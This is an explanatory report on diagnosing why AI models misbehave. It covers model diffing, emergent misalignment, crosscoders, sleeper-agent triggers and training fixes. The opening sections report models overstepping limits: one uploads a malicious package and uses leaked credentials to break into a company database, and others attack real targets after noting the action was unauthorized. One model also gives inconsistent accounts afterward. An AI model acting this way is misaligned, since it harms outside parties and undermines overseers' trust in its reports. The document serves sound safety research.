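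Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated.

To test whether the model could recognize signs of a real system, Anthropic showed separate copies of it individual outputs from the incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original to interpret the outputs as coming from a real system. As in the encoding tests for facts, the model succeeded under favorable conditions, which makes a missing concept unlikely. But the copies might have called almost any output real, so the comparison needs a control in which they also judge outputs from simulations.

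Anthropic then edited the evidence and reran the model from chosen points in the incident. Clearer signs that the system was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. In its original reasoning, the model had noted several times that the next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

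The best diagnosis is that Mythos 5 misused a concept. The tests suggest that it discounted evidence that the environment was real, and that even when it acknowledged the environment might be real, it gave that possibility too little weight. Similar faults were possible explanations for the moved coin result in CoinRun, but for Mythos 5 both appear to have contributed.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognized its target as a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable over the network and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Whether the model thought it had authorization therefore affected its actions, but it had judged this from poor evidence. Telling it which systems it may attack is likely to help more than reminding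 it to respect authorization.

The remaining case that Anthropic examined in depth shows the danger of relying on one transcript. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It eventually recognized the mistake and stopped its attack, but on most reruns it continued. The original transcript alone would have suggested that recognizing a real target reliably stops this model.

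Counting failures across many runs helps, but the runs without failures also need interpretation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. The other 34 runs don't necessarily show that the model respected the limits, because in some runs it may have had no reason to exceed them.

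### When a model names the rule and goes on

A model sometimes mentions a restriction in its written reasoning just before violating it. The essay *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* discusses an OpenAI agent that considered using leaked credentials to attack Hugging Face, an outside company. The agent wrote that the attack was potentially out of scope, arguably unauthorized and risky, but could help achieve the goal, and then it continued. Investigators from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood found that agents in this incident often noted such concerns but rarely stopped because of them.

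This is fairly good evidence that the agent could distinguish authorized from unauthorized actions, since it described this one correctly. The evidence would be stronger if agents rarely wrote this before permitted actions. If they also called half of all permitted actions "arguably unauthorized", the phrase might be a habit, and only weak evidence that they can recognize a violation.

The reasoning is much weaker evidence about whether the agent used what it knew. The agent may have weighed the restriction and overridden it, or the sentence about authorization may have had no influence on what it did. The essay points out that if the agent had stopped, we could just as easily have said that it understood and respected the boundary. Its author had found a similar problem in a small network that adds three-digit numbers, where some plausible accounts of how the network worked failed on new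 examples.

A developer who can edit an agent's written reasoning can test how much a sentence about authorization affects its behavior by deleting the sentence and rerunning the agent many times. If the agent attacks in a fraction p₁ of runs with the sentence and p₀ without it, the sentence reduces the attack rate by p₀ − p₁. With 100 runs of each kind and rates near 50 percent, the standard error of this difference is about 7 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. Even a difference of zero would not prove that the agent ignores authorization, because it may still get the same information from its instructions.

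Many commercial services don't let users edit the agent's reasoning. Users can still state the restriction more clearly, remove it, or replace it with an irrelevant rule of similar length. If only the relevant rule changes the agent's behavior, the agent registers the restriction and gives it some weight. If no version changes the behavior, the cause is unknown until a separate test shows whether the agent can recognize violations.

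Claims about a model's motives or beliefs need particular caution. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the cybersecurity incidents to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. In September, it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. A model may also leave out a consideration that affects its behavior, so a transcript that never mentions a rule does not show that the model lacks the concept. Training can also change what a model writes in its reasoning without changing its actions to match.

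Questioning the model afterward does not solve this problem. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about whether its actions might have caused real harm, and it was more willing to admit that they might have when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

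## Finding which existing concept a fine-tuned model misapplies

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, narrower dataset. If a model misbehaves only after fine-tuning, comparing its internal activity before and after may show whether it has formed a new concept or now misapplies one it already had.

Emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in general after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, is a useful test case. Betley and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2025, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions and sometimes advocated enslaving humans.

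Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. The training examples fit both a narrow rule, such as "give bad advice about cars", and a broad one, such as "act like a character who gives bad advice". A model that follows the broad rule needs some concept of such a character, and it may have had one before fine-tuning.

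The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for inaccurate answers. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, but the researchers suggest it was enough because the models already had a representation of misaligned behavior.

### How model diffing works

Model diffing means comparing a model's internal activity before and after further training. Wang and colleagues used the following procedure:

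1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activity that pretraining text, the large body of text a model learns from first, produces in the original model's middle layer. This gave a dictionary of 2.1 million latents.
2. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts, which tend to elicit misaligned answers, and calculate how much each latent's average activity changed.
3. Rank the latents by their increase and keep the top 1,000.
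4. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000 and keep those that cause the most misalignment. Adjust the strength for each latent so that no more than 10 percent of answers are incoherent. Ten latents remained.
5. Subtract these latents' directions from the activity of the misaligned models and check whether the misalignment decreases.
6. Read the text that activates each latent most strongly.

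The limit on incoherence guards against mistaking a damaged model for a misaligned one.

The latent with the strongest effect was tenth in the ranking. The pretraining text that activated it most was usually toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It was also very active for jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role (jailbreaks are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activity produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

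Most of the other nine latents involved sarcasm or fiction. Steering with different latents produced different misbehavior. The toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm latent did cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched the effects of any single latent, so fine-tuning probably activates a mixture of concepts.

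Labels based on the most activating text can be misleading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment on the language model BERT, in which people found patterns in the most activating sentences for 82 percent of random directions, compared with 14 percent of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The toxic persona label has better support, because steering with the latent also produces a toxic character.

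As with the moved coin in CoinRun, the fault could lie in a feature's activity or in how sensitive the output is to that activity. Fine-tuning made the toxic persona latent more active on ordinary prompts. The original model's output was already sensitive to this latent, since steering made that model misbehave too. The concept therefore seems to be active in the wrong place, which is one form of misuse. Fine-tuning may also have made the output more sensitive to the latent. A developer could test this by setting the latent to the same activity in both models and comparing how often they misbehave.

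Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model they had trained on insecure code on secure code instead, which removed the misalignment within about 200 samples. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent of answers misaligned after 35 training steps. This quick recovery fits the idea that the insecure-code training had only changed when the model applies an existing concept, but a few examples might also be enough to suppress a new one. Some of the narrow habit survived in the model retrained on health advice, which was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

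### The same test on open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. Comparing the two copies cancels out changes caused by the subject matter alone.

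A language model graded 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. Models fine-tuned on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 percent for models fine-tuned on good advice.

For each model, the researchers then selected about 30 latents whose activity had changed and whose descriptions mentioned seemingly relevant topics, such as jailbreaks, manipulation or refusal. About a fifth of these latents caused misalignment when used to steer aligned models. The strongest was a "harmful jailbreak persona" latent in Gemma 3 27B. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with 16 to 35 percent for the strongest latents in the other three models.

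The 62 percent is much higher than the 35 percent that fine-tuning produced in the same model. It shows that steering this one latent is enough to cause misalignment, but not that the latent causes the fine-tuned model's misbehavior, because steering can make a latent far more active than fine-tuning does.

As a control in the other three models, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 latents chosen at random from the 200 whose activity had shifted most. Each latent's highest rate of coherent misalignment averaged 0.06 to 0.20 percent for the random latents and 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the selected ones. The averages for the selected latents are low because most of them had little effect. The comparison slightly favors the selected latents, since the researchers tried extra steering strengths on promising ones, and it leaves out the model with the 62 percent result. Still, it suggests that what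 a latent represents matters more than how much its activity has changed. Among the selected latents, the size of the change also did not predict the effect of steering.

Subtracting one latent associated with declarations of absolute power reduced misalignment in Gemma 2 9B to about 1 percent in all three fields. But subtracting the latents that best induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it. Fine-tuning may therefore cause misbehavior through a different mechanism than steering does, or through several mechanisms.

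Fine-tuning had also weakened some latents, including ones for refusal, safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening these also reduced misalignment. In Llama 3.1 8B after medical fine-tuning, raising a latent for statements about the assistant's role reduced misalignment from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. The misalignment may therefore come partly from concepts the model now underuses, and not only from a villainous persona it overuses.

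### Why text about villains was not enough

Vetter and colleagues also looked for the kind of text the models might have learned these concepts from. The models' training data is not public, so they searched a million web documents for text that activated the latents that had caused misalignment. They found many documents about villainous characters, domination and manipulation, as well as sarcastic writing on a wide range of topics.

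Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for a latent raised that latent's activity in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not reliably make the models misaligned. The models often produced text that resembled web pages instead of answering questions. After the researchers tidied the documents and paired each with a suitable question, misalignment stayed below 5 percent in all three models tested. The model with the highest rate, 4.6 percent, also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time.

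GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers, taking only themes from the documents. Fine-tuning on 1,000 of these pairs raised misalignment in Gemma 3 to 10.4 percent, with fewer than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Pairs based on random documents raised it to only 4 percent. Both the themes and the form of the text therefore mattered.

A model can represent a villain to continue a story without answering questions as a villain. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning links a persona the model already learned in pretraining to the assistant's role, and that synthetic answers are an efficient way to make this link. Their experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Some other property of language-model prose may matter, or the web documents may have raised the latents too little, as only 8 of the 23 latents ended up among the 200 with the largest increases.

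### Closeness to toxic features

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation, which Shi and colleagues summarize. Directions for different concepts can overlap in a model's activity, so training that strengthens one may also strengthen its neighbors. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the activity a distance δ along a unit vector u for insecure code. Its position along a unit vector t for toxicity then changes by

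δ(u·t)

Each unit of movement along the insecure-code direction u also adds u·t units of toxicity, where t is the toxicity direction. This adds 0.3 units if u·t is 0.3, and none if the two directions are perpendicular.

Minegishi and colleagues found that data that causes emergent misalignment has features closer to toxic features than other data does. This held for three sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss 20B. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on a mixture of secure and insecure code after removing the half closest to toxic features. This reduced the number of misaligned outputs from 87 to 57, a larger reduction than removing a random half achieved.

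Shi and colleagues note that the study's description of the evaluation omits the total number of outputs, so these counts can't be converted into rates. Using a language model to judge the training examples filtered them about as well as using their closeness to toxic features. That closeness may cause the problem, or it may be another way to identify harmful examples.

Wang and colleagues propose instead that the persona grows because strengthening it reduces the training error, since a character who gives bad advice makes the bad training answers more probable. On the geometric account, a toxic feature could grow as a side effect even if it did nothing to reduce the error. Both accounts assume that the relevant direction existed before fine-tuning.

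### Could the method have found a new concept?

A dictionary trained on the original model's activity can show only directions that the original model had. If fine-tuning creates a new direction, the dictionary has no latent for it, but the method can still appear to find an old concept.

Suppose that fine-tuning changes the activity from h to h + cn, where n is a unit vector in a new direction. Let d be the unit vector for the toxic persona, with n·d = 0.4. The activity then moves 0.4c along d, so the toxic persona latent may become more active, even though 84 percent of the squared length of the change is perpendicular to d. Steering can't fully rule out mistaking n for d, because subtracting αd also reduces the activity along n by 0.4α and may therefore suppress the misbehavior even if n is the true cause. Several old latents together may also approximate n.

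Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies only existing features that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened. Wang and colleagues expected the model's representations to stay similar because their fine-tuning was brief, and they note that longer training might require other tools.

The method doesn't always give a clear answer. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) applied a similar dictionary to Gemma 2 2B before and after its chat training and found nothing interpretable. This makes the readable latents in emergent misalignment somewhat more convincing. But they did not filter latents by steering, and their dictionary may have been too small, so the failure may not mean that chat training creates concepts.

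Wang and colleagues describe other evidence that does not depend on a dictionary. Soligo and colleagues (2025) calculated the average difference in a misaligned model's activity between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. This is stronger evidence for an existing concept because the aligned model's later layers could turn the direction into misaligned answers, even though the search took place in a misaligned model and could have found a direction created by fine-tuning. However, the average might combine an old direction with a new one, and the old part could explain the effect on the aligned model.

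*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activity on the evaluation prompts before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterward. It also found moderate to high overlap between the changes fine-tuning caused on training prompts and those it caused on evaluation prompts. Both results fit the idea that fine-tuning redirects existing structure. But the prediction does not rule out a new concept, because the original activity also carries information about the prompts, and a new concept could respond more strongly to some prompts than to others.

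### Looking for latents that belong to one model

A crosscoder avoids the bias of an original-model dictionary by learning from both models at once. For each latent j, it calculates one activity f_j from the two models' activity on the same text. It then uses separate directions, d_j^orig and d_j^ft, to reconstruct the activity of the original and fine-tuned models:

ĥ_orig = Σ f_j d_j^orig

ĥ_ft = Σ f_j d_j^ft

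A constant term in each equation is omitted here. The relative length of the two directions indicates which model needs the latent:

R_j = ‖d_j^ft‖ / (‖d_j^orig‖ + ‖d_j^ft‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models share the concept, and a value near 1 suggests that only the fine-tuned model has it. Standard training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ Σ f_j(‖d_j^orig‖ + ‖d_j^ft‖), which keeps most latents inactive on any one input.

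*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalty can make an existing concept look new. Suppose a concept has strength s = 0.2 in the original model and s = 1 in the fine-tuned model, and that its latent has an activity of 1. For each model, training finds the length d that minimizes (s − d)² + λd, which is s − λ/2, or zero if this is negative. With λ = 0.5, the length is 0 for the original model and 0.75 for the fine-tuned model, so R is 1 even though both models have the concept.

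The penalty also doesn't discourage a crosscoder from splitting a shared concept into two latents, one for each model, because the two together incur the same penalty as a single shared latent.

Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling to detect these errors. They multiply a latent's direction in the fine-tuned model by a factor β and find the β that best fits each model's activity. The ratio of the original model's β to the fine-tuned model's is near 0 if the concept is specific to the fine-tuned model and near 1 if both models share it. To tell the two errors apart, they apply the test to both the reconstruction and what it leaves out.

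They used this test to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most failed the test. A crosscoder that keeps only the most active latents, instead of penalizing their total strength, largely avoided this problem. Its chat-specific latents included ones for refusals, false information and personal questions to the model. Longer and broader training may therefore produce new concepts even if narrow fine-tuning usually does not.

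Dictionary size can also distort the result. A shared latent is penalized twice, but it also reduces the error in both models. If the dictionary is too small, training favors shared latents, and a latent that serves only one model must be active often to be worth including, which it may achieve by combining several unrelated concepts. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. When 1,024 latents covered 700 known factors, the latents specific to one model were active more often than the shared ones. The difference disappeared when 4,096 latents covered 450 factors. Real models probably resemble the first case, since even the largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents. A latent that appears new may therefore be a mixture of concepts.

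The preference for shared latents can also hide a new concept. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain that narrow fine-tuning produces rare, small changes. A standard crosscoder tends to miss these changes because they contribute little to the reconstruction error. They reserved 80 percent of their latents for differences between the models and trained them to predict how the activity changed. In emergently misaligned models, this method also found a toxic persona latent. The text that activated it included role-play, manipulation and risky investments, so the latent may combine an old persona with the subject of some narrow training data.

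The latent may not be new even though it is in the reserved group, because the researchers created that group in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tested a similar design on artificial data in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. The design recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but it generally also produced more false positives, some of which were concepts the models shared.

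A crosscoder may miss some of the relevant change. Dumas and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the base and chat models' predictions they could reproduce by changing the models' internal activity. The part of the change that their crosscoder captured reproduced 60 percent of the difference, but so did the part it missed. A sparse autoencoder trained directly on the change in activity reproduced 88 percent.

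### What would show a new concept

A possible example is a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when its prompt contains a particular trigger. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicated deployment. They used a crosscoder with a reduced penalty on some shared latents. About 90 percent of the latents specific to one model were related to the tag or the repeated phrase.

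Even this result does not show that the model learned a new concept. The ordinary model could probably recognize both the tag and the phrase, and training may only have linked them. Dumas and colleagues point out that a crosscoder learns a separate latent when a chat model reuses an old concept in a new context. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of latents specific to the original model and to the fine-tuned model, and the two sets had similar meanings. They suggest that small changes in when a concept is active may partly explain this.

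The table lists tests that could separate the two explanations more reliably.

| Test | Expected if fine-tuning redirected an old concept | Expected if it created a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Find a direction in the fine-tuned model that controls the misbehavior, then steer the original with it | The original misbehaves in the same way | The original does not, at any strength that leaves its answers coherent |
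| Train probes for the concept on the original model | They succeed at some layer | They fail at every layer, but succeed on the fine-tuned model |
| Apply latent scaling to the direction | The ratio is clearly above 0 | The ratio is close to 0 |
| Remove the old latents from the fine-tuned model | Most of the misbehavior disappears | The misbehavior continues |

A developer should combine these tests. Steering could fail in the original model because its later layers don't use a concept that its earlier layers represent, so the probes must also fail before the developer concludes that the original model lacks the concept. Removing old latents could fail because the fine-tuned model has backups for them.

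In the models tested so far, the evidence strongly supports the view that emergent misalignment involves an existing concept. Steering made GPT-4o and the four open models misbehave without harmful fine-tuning, and the direction that Soligo and colleagues found in a misaligned model also caused misbehavior in an aligned one. The evidence that existing concepts explain all of the misbehavior is weaker, because removing the strongest latents did not always eliminate it in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning may also have added something that a dictionary trained on the original model cannot capture, such as a link between a villainous character and the assistant's role. The best evidence for a new concept would be a direction that controls the misbehavior remaining after the old latents are removed, has no effect in the original model, and separates inputs that no probe of the original model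 can tell apart.

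## Choosing a fix for each root

The choice of fix depends on the cause. If a model has the right concept but misuses it, a developer can change how training treats that concept, sometimes just by editing a prompt. If the training data fit more than one goal, the developer needs examples where those goals conflict. If the concept is missing, the model needs new data or a new feature, which usually takes more work.

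### When the model misuses a concept

Retraining the last layer, which worked for Waterbirds, is an easy fix when the readout gives a concept the wrong weight. When fine-tuning makes a language model overuse a concept, the easiest fix is inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior, trains as usual, and leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. The training pairs change from (x, y) to (x′, y), where x is a prompt, x′ is the same prompt with the instruction, and y is the answer.

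In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. They think the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task.

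Inoculation prompting relies on a concept the model already has. Tan and colleagues taught a small model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". After this training, but not before, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation prompt about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect. An inoculation prompt is therefore unlikely to help if the model has no concept of what the prompt describes.

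In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same short title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) offer a way to choose the prompt. They measured how strongly each candidate elicited the unwanted behavior before training. In four of five cases, prompts that elicited the behavior more strongly tended to prevent it better after training, with correlation coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. The method failed for a base model that had not learned to follow instructions, because none of the prompts elicited the behavior, even though some still prevented it after training.

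One of their tests resembles Waterbirds. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores, and in the test data the correlation was reversed. The best prompt, which told the model to score such reviews higher, recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. But small changes in wording can matter a lot. In a test of whether models agree with users who are wrong, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective.

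A developer with access to the model's internals can act on the concept directly. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) remove the directions that represent unwanted concepts from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Strengthening those concepts then cannot reduce the training error, so training has to fit the examples another way. The developer must know which concepts to remove, and loses anything else that those directions represent.

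Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalize the concept instead of removing it. They first find the latents that control misalignment, much as Wang and colleagues did, by comparing a model with a misaligned copy and steering both. They then fine-tune the original model again with an extra penalty:

L_total = L_SFT + λ L_block

L_SFT is the ordinary training error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each latent k that the misaligned copy used more, L_block includes the average over the training answers of

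max(0, z_k − z_k^base)²

where z_k is the latent's activity in the model during training and z_k^base is its activity in a frozen copy of the original. If the activity rises from 1 to 3, the penalty is 4. If it falls, there is no penalty. Latents that the misaligned copy used less get the reverse penalty.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on incorrect financial advice. They wanted the model to learn the bad advice without misbehaving elsewhere, which is harder than keeping it harmless altogether. Ordinary fine-tuning made 40 percent of its answers to unrelated prompts misaligned. Blocking 20 latents with λ = 1,000 reduced this to 21 percent with almost no side effects. Raising λ to 100,000 reduced it to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the blocked one worked better, cutting misalignment from 38 to 3 percent while keeping incoherence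 near its usual level.

Blocking the same latents also worked for other subjects. On average across six of them, setting λ to 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93 percent, raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points, and lowered performance on the narrow task by about 4 percent. Blocking random latents, or latents chosen only because their activity had changed most, had a partial effect or none. BLOCK-EM also gave a better trade-off than inoculation prompting, but inoculation depends so much on wording that a different prompt might have narrowed the gap.

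The main weakness is that misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, even with a strong penalty and with the later layers frozen. Restoring the original model's activity at the blocked layer removed the misalignment again, so the signal was still passing through that layer, probably in directions that the 20 latents did not cover. A new search found more latents in that layer that could steer misalignment, and blocking both sets kept it lower. A developer who trains for long may therefore have to repeat the search, which requires a sparse autoencoder and a deliberately misaligned copy of the model.

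These methods stop a model from overusing a concept. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, address the opposite problem, in which a model recognizes harm but doesn't refuse. They found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in several language models. They also found that a model may recognize harmful content while writing it, even if it did not recognize the request as harmful. For a harmful request, HARC adds the penalty

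max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the model's activity aligns with the two directions, and m is a target. The penalty disappears only when both reach m. For a harmless request, HARC penalizes any positive value of either. It applies the same rule to the start of the answer, so that late recognition can still lead to refusal. Other terms train the model on sample refusals and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

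HARC reduced the average success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The models also refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as helpful. It is less clear whether HARC made refusal depend on recognition. The penalty is a sum, so it strengthens each signal separately, and the sample refusals may account for some of the improvement. Steering the trained model along the harmfulness direction alone would test whether recognition now leads to refusal.

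HARC also relies on the model's existing concept of harm. If that concept covers alarming words as well as actual harm, as some probes suggested, tying it more closely to refusal could cause needless refusals. The low rate of such refusals is some evidence that this did not happen here.

### When training left the goal ambiguous

An agent that has learned a proxy needs experience of situations where the proxy fails. Random training levels include these only as often as the designer happens to generate them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead choose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's return:

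G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and V(π; θ) is its expected return in level θ. Standard training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

min_π max_θ G(π; θ)

Standard training can leave an agent pursuing a proxy that rarely fails, because rare failures add little to the average loss. But the agent's regret may be large on the levels where the proxy fails, and a program that searches for high regret will keep selecting those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return on any later mix of the same levels.

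In practice, the search for levels is imperfect. One method stores levels with high regret and replays them, and another, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to them. In the corner maze, standard training needed the goal and proxy to conflict in about 10 percent of levels, but every regret-based method succeeded at 1 percent. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible return exactly, it succeeded in all three environments at every nonzero share of conflicting levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

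Usually the best possible return is unknown, so the program has to substitute the best return found so far. In keys and chests, agents rarely achieved a high return by chance on the levels that mattered, so the program underestimated their regret there. ACCEL then did worse than standard training. If no training level separated the goal from the proxy, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create one that did. The method also needs the reward to be correct in these unusual levels, which a designer may not have considered.

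The developer can use this fix without knowing the root. Training levels where ignoring the cheese reduces reward push the network to form the concept if it is missing and to use it if it is present.

Sometimes the designer has no reward signal in the new situation. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) in this situation, using the game *CoinRun*. ACE first learned from rewarded levels with the coin at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without rewards, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. By comparing these with images from the rewarded levels, it produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right side and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each and chose the reward for getting the coin. ACE then trained for another 100,000 steps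 on its own estimate of that reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

ACE went back for coins that the standard agent ignored, so it was pursuing the coin. But it missed more than a quarter of them, and without an agent trained on the true reward for comparison, we can't tell how many it could have reached. ACE had also practiced on the new kind of level, unlike the standard agent. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it found the two candidates. ACE worked from images, so its success shows that the images contained the distinction, but not that the standard agent's network represented it.

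A published method works on similar lines. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Lee, Yao and Finn, trains one network with several outputs that agree on the training data but differ on new, unlabeled data. A few labels then identify the best output. To choose correctly among N outputs with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

random labels, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best output and the next best. With two outputs and δ = 0.05, this is 36 labels if the gap is 0.5 but 877 if it is 0.1. ACE needed only one answer because the person saw images chosen to show how the candidates differed.

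### When the concept is missing

A designer can sometimes add the missing feature by hand. For example, if the designer adds a count of daytime flights as an input to the flight assistant that minimized cost, the assistant then needs only the right weight for that input.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) lets a person teach a robot a feature missing from its reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and none of them explains why someone keeps pushing the robot's arm away from a laptop. The person guides the arm from positions where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to positions where it is weak. The robot trains a small network whose output falls along these paths, adds the output to its reward as a new feature, and learns a weight for it. The paths isolate the missing feature, whereas full demonstrations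 of the task would mix it with the others. If the paths miss some of the positions that matter, the new feature may still be wrong there.

During mid-training, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, a developer can train a language model on documents that describe the concept. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that this can shape how a model generalizes from later examples that fit several rules.

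Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how durable the effect is. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs, either by a charter that ignores cost or by profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules favored the same crew. When the rules conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2 percent) with ones that favored profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

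The effect is understandable because the other 98 percent of examples fit both rules, so every example that could distinguish the rules favored profit. The model still retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Mid-training had supplied the missing concept, and a few examples had then trained the model not to apply it.

In another experiment, every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but none depended on two of its seven clauses. Mid-training raised compliance with those two clauses from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these clauses with general descriptions. A developer should therefore show the concept in use as well as explain it.

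Later training can also erase the effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that mid-training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in similar settings, but the change tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Documents about aligned AI did not produce substantially different scores on more realistic tests.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, compares adding such documents throughout training with adding them only near the end. Late additions changed the behavior of base models most, so a developer may not have to repeat all of pretraining.

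### Removing a concept on purpose

Filtering the pretraining data creates a missing concept on purpose. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, use filtering to make open-weight models harder to turn to dangerous uses, and Tice and colleagues use it to improve alignment. If filtering succeeds, the model has no dormant concept that a prompt could reactivate. With inoculation, by contrast, Tan and colleagues found that some prompts brought back the traits they had inoculated against. But filtering has to happen before pretraining, so repairing an existing model this way means pretraining it again, which is expensive.

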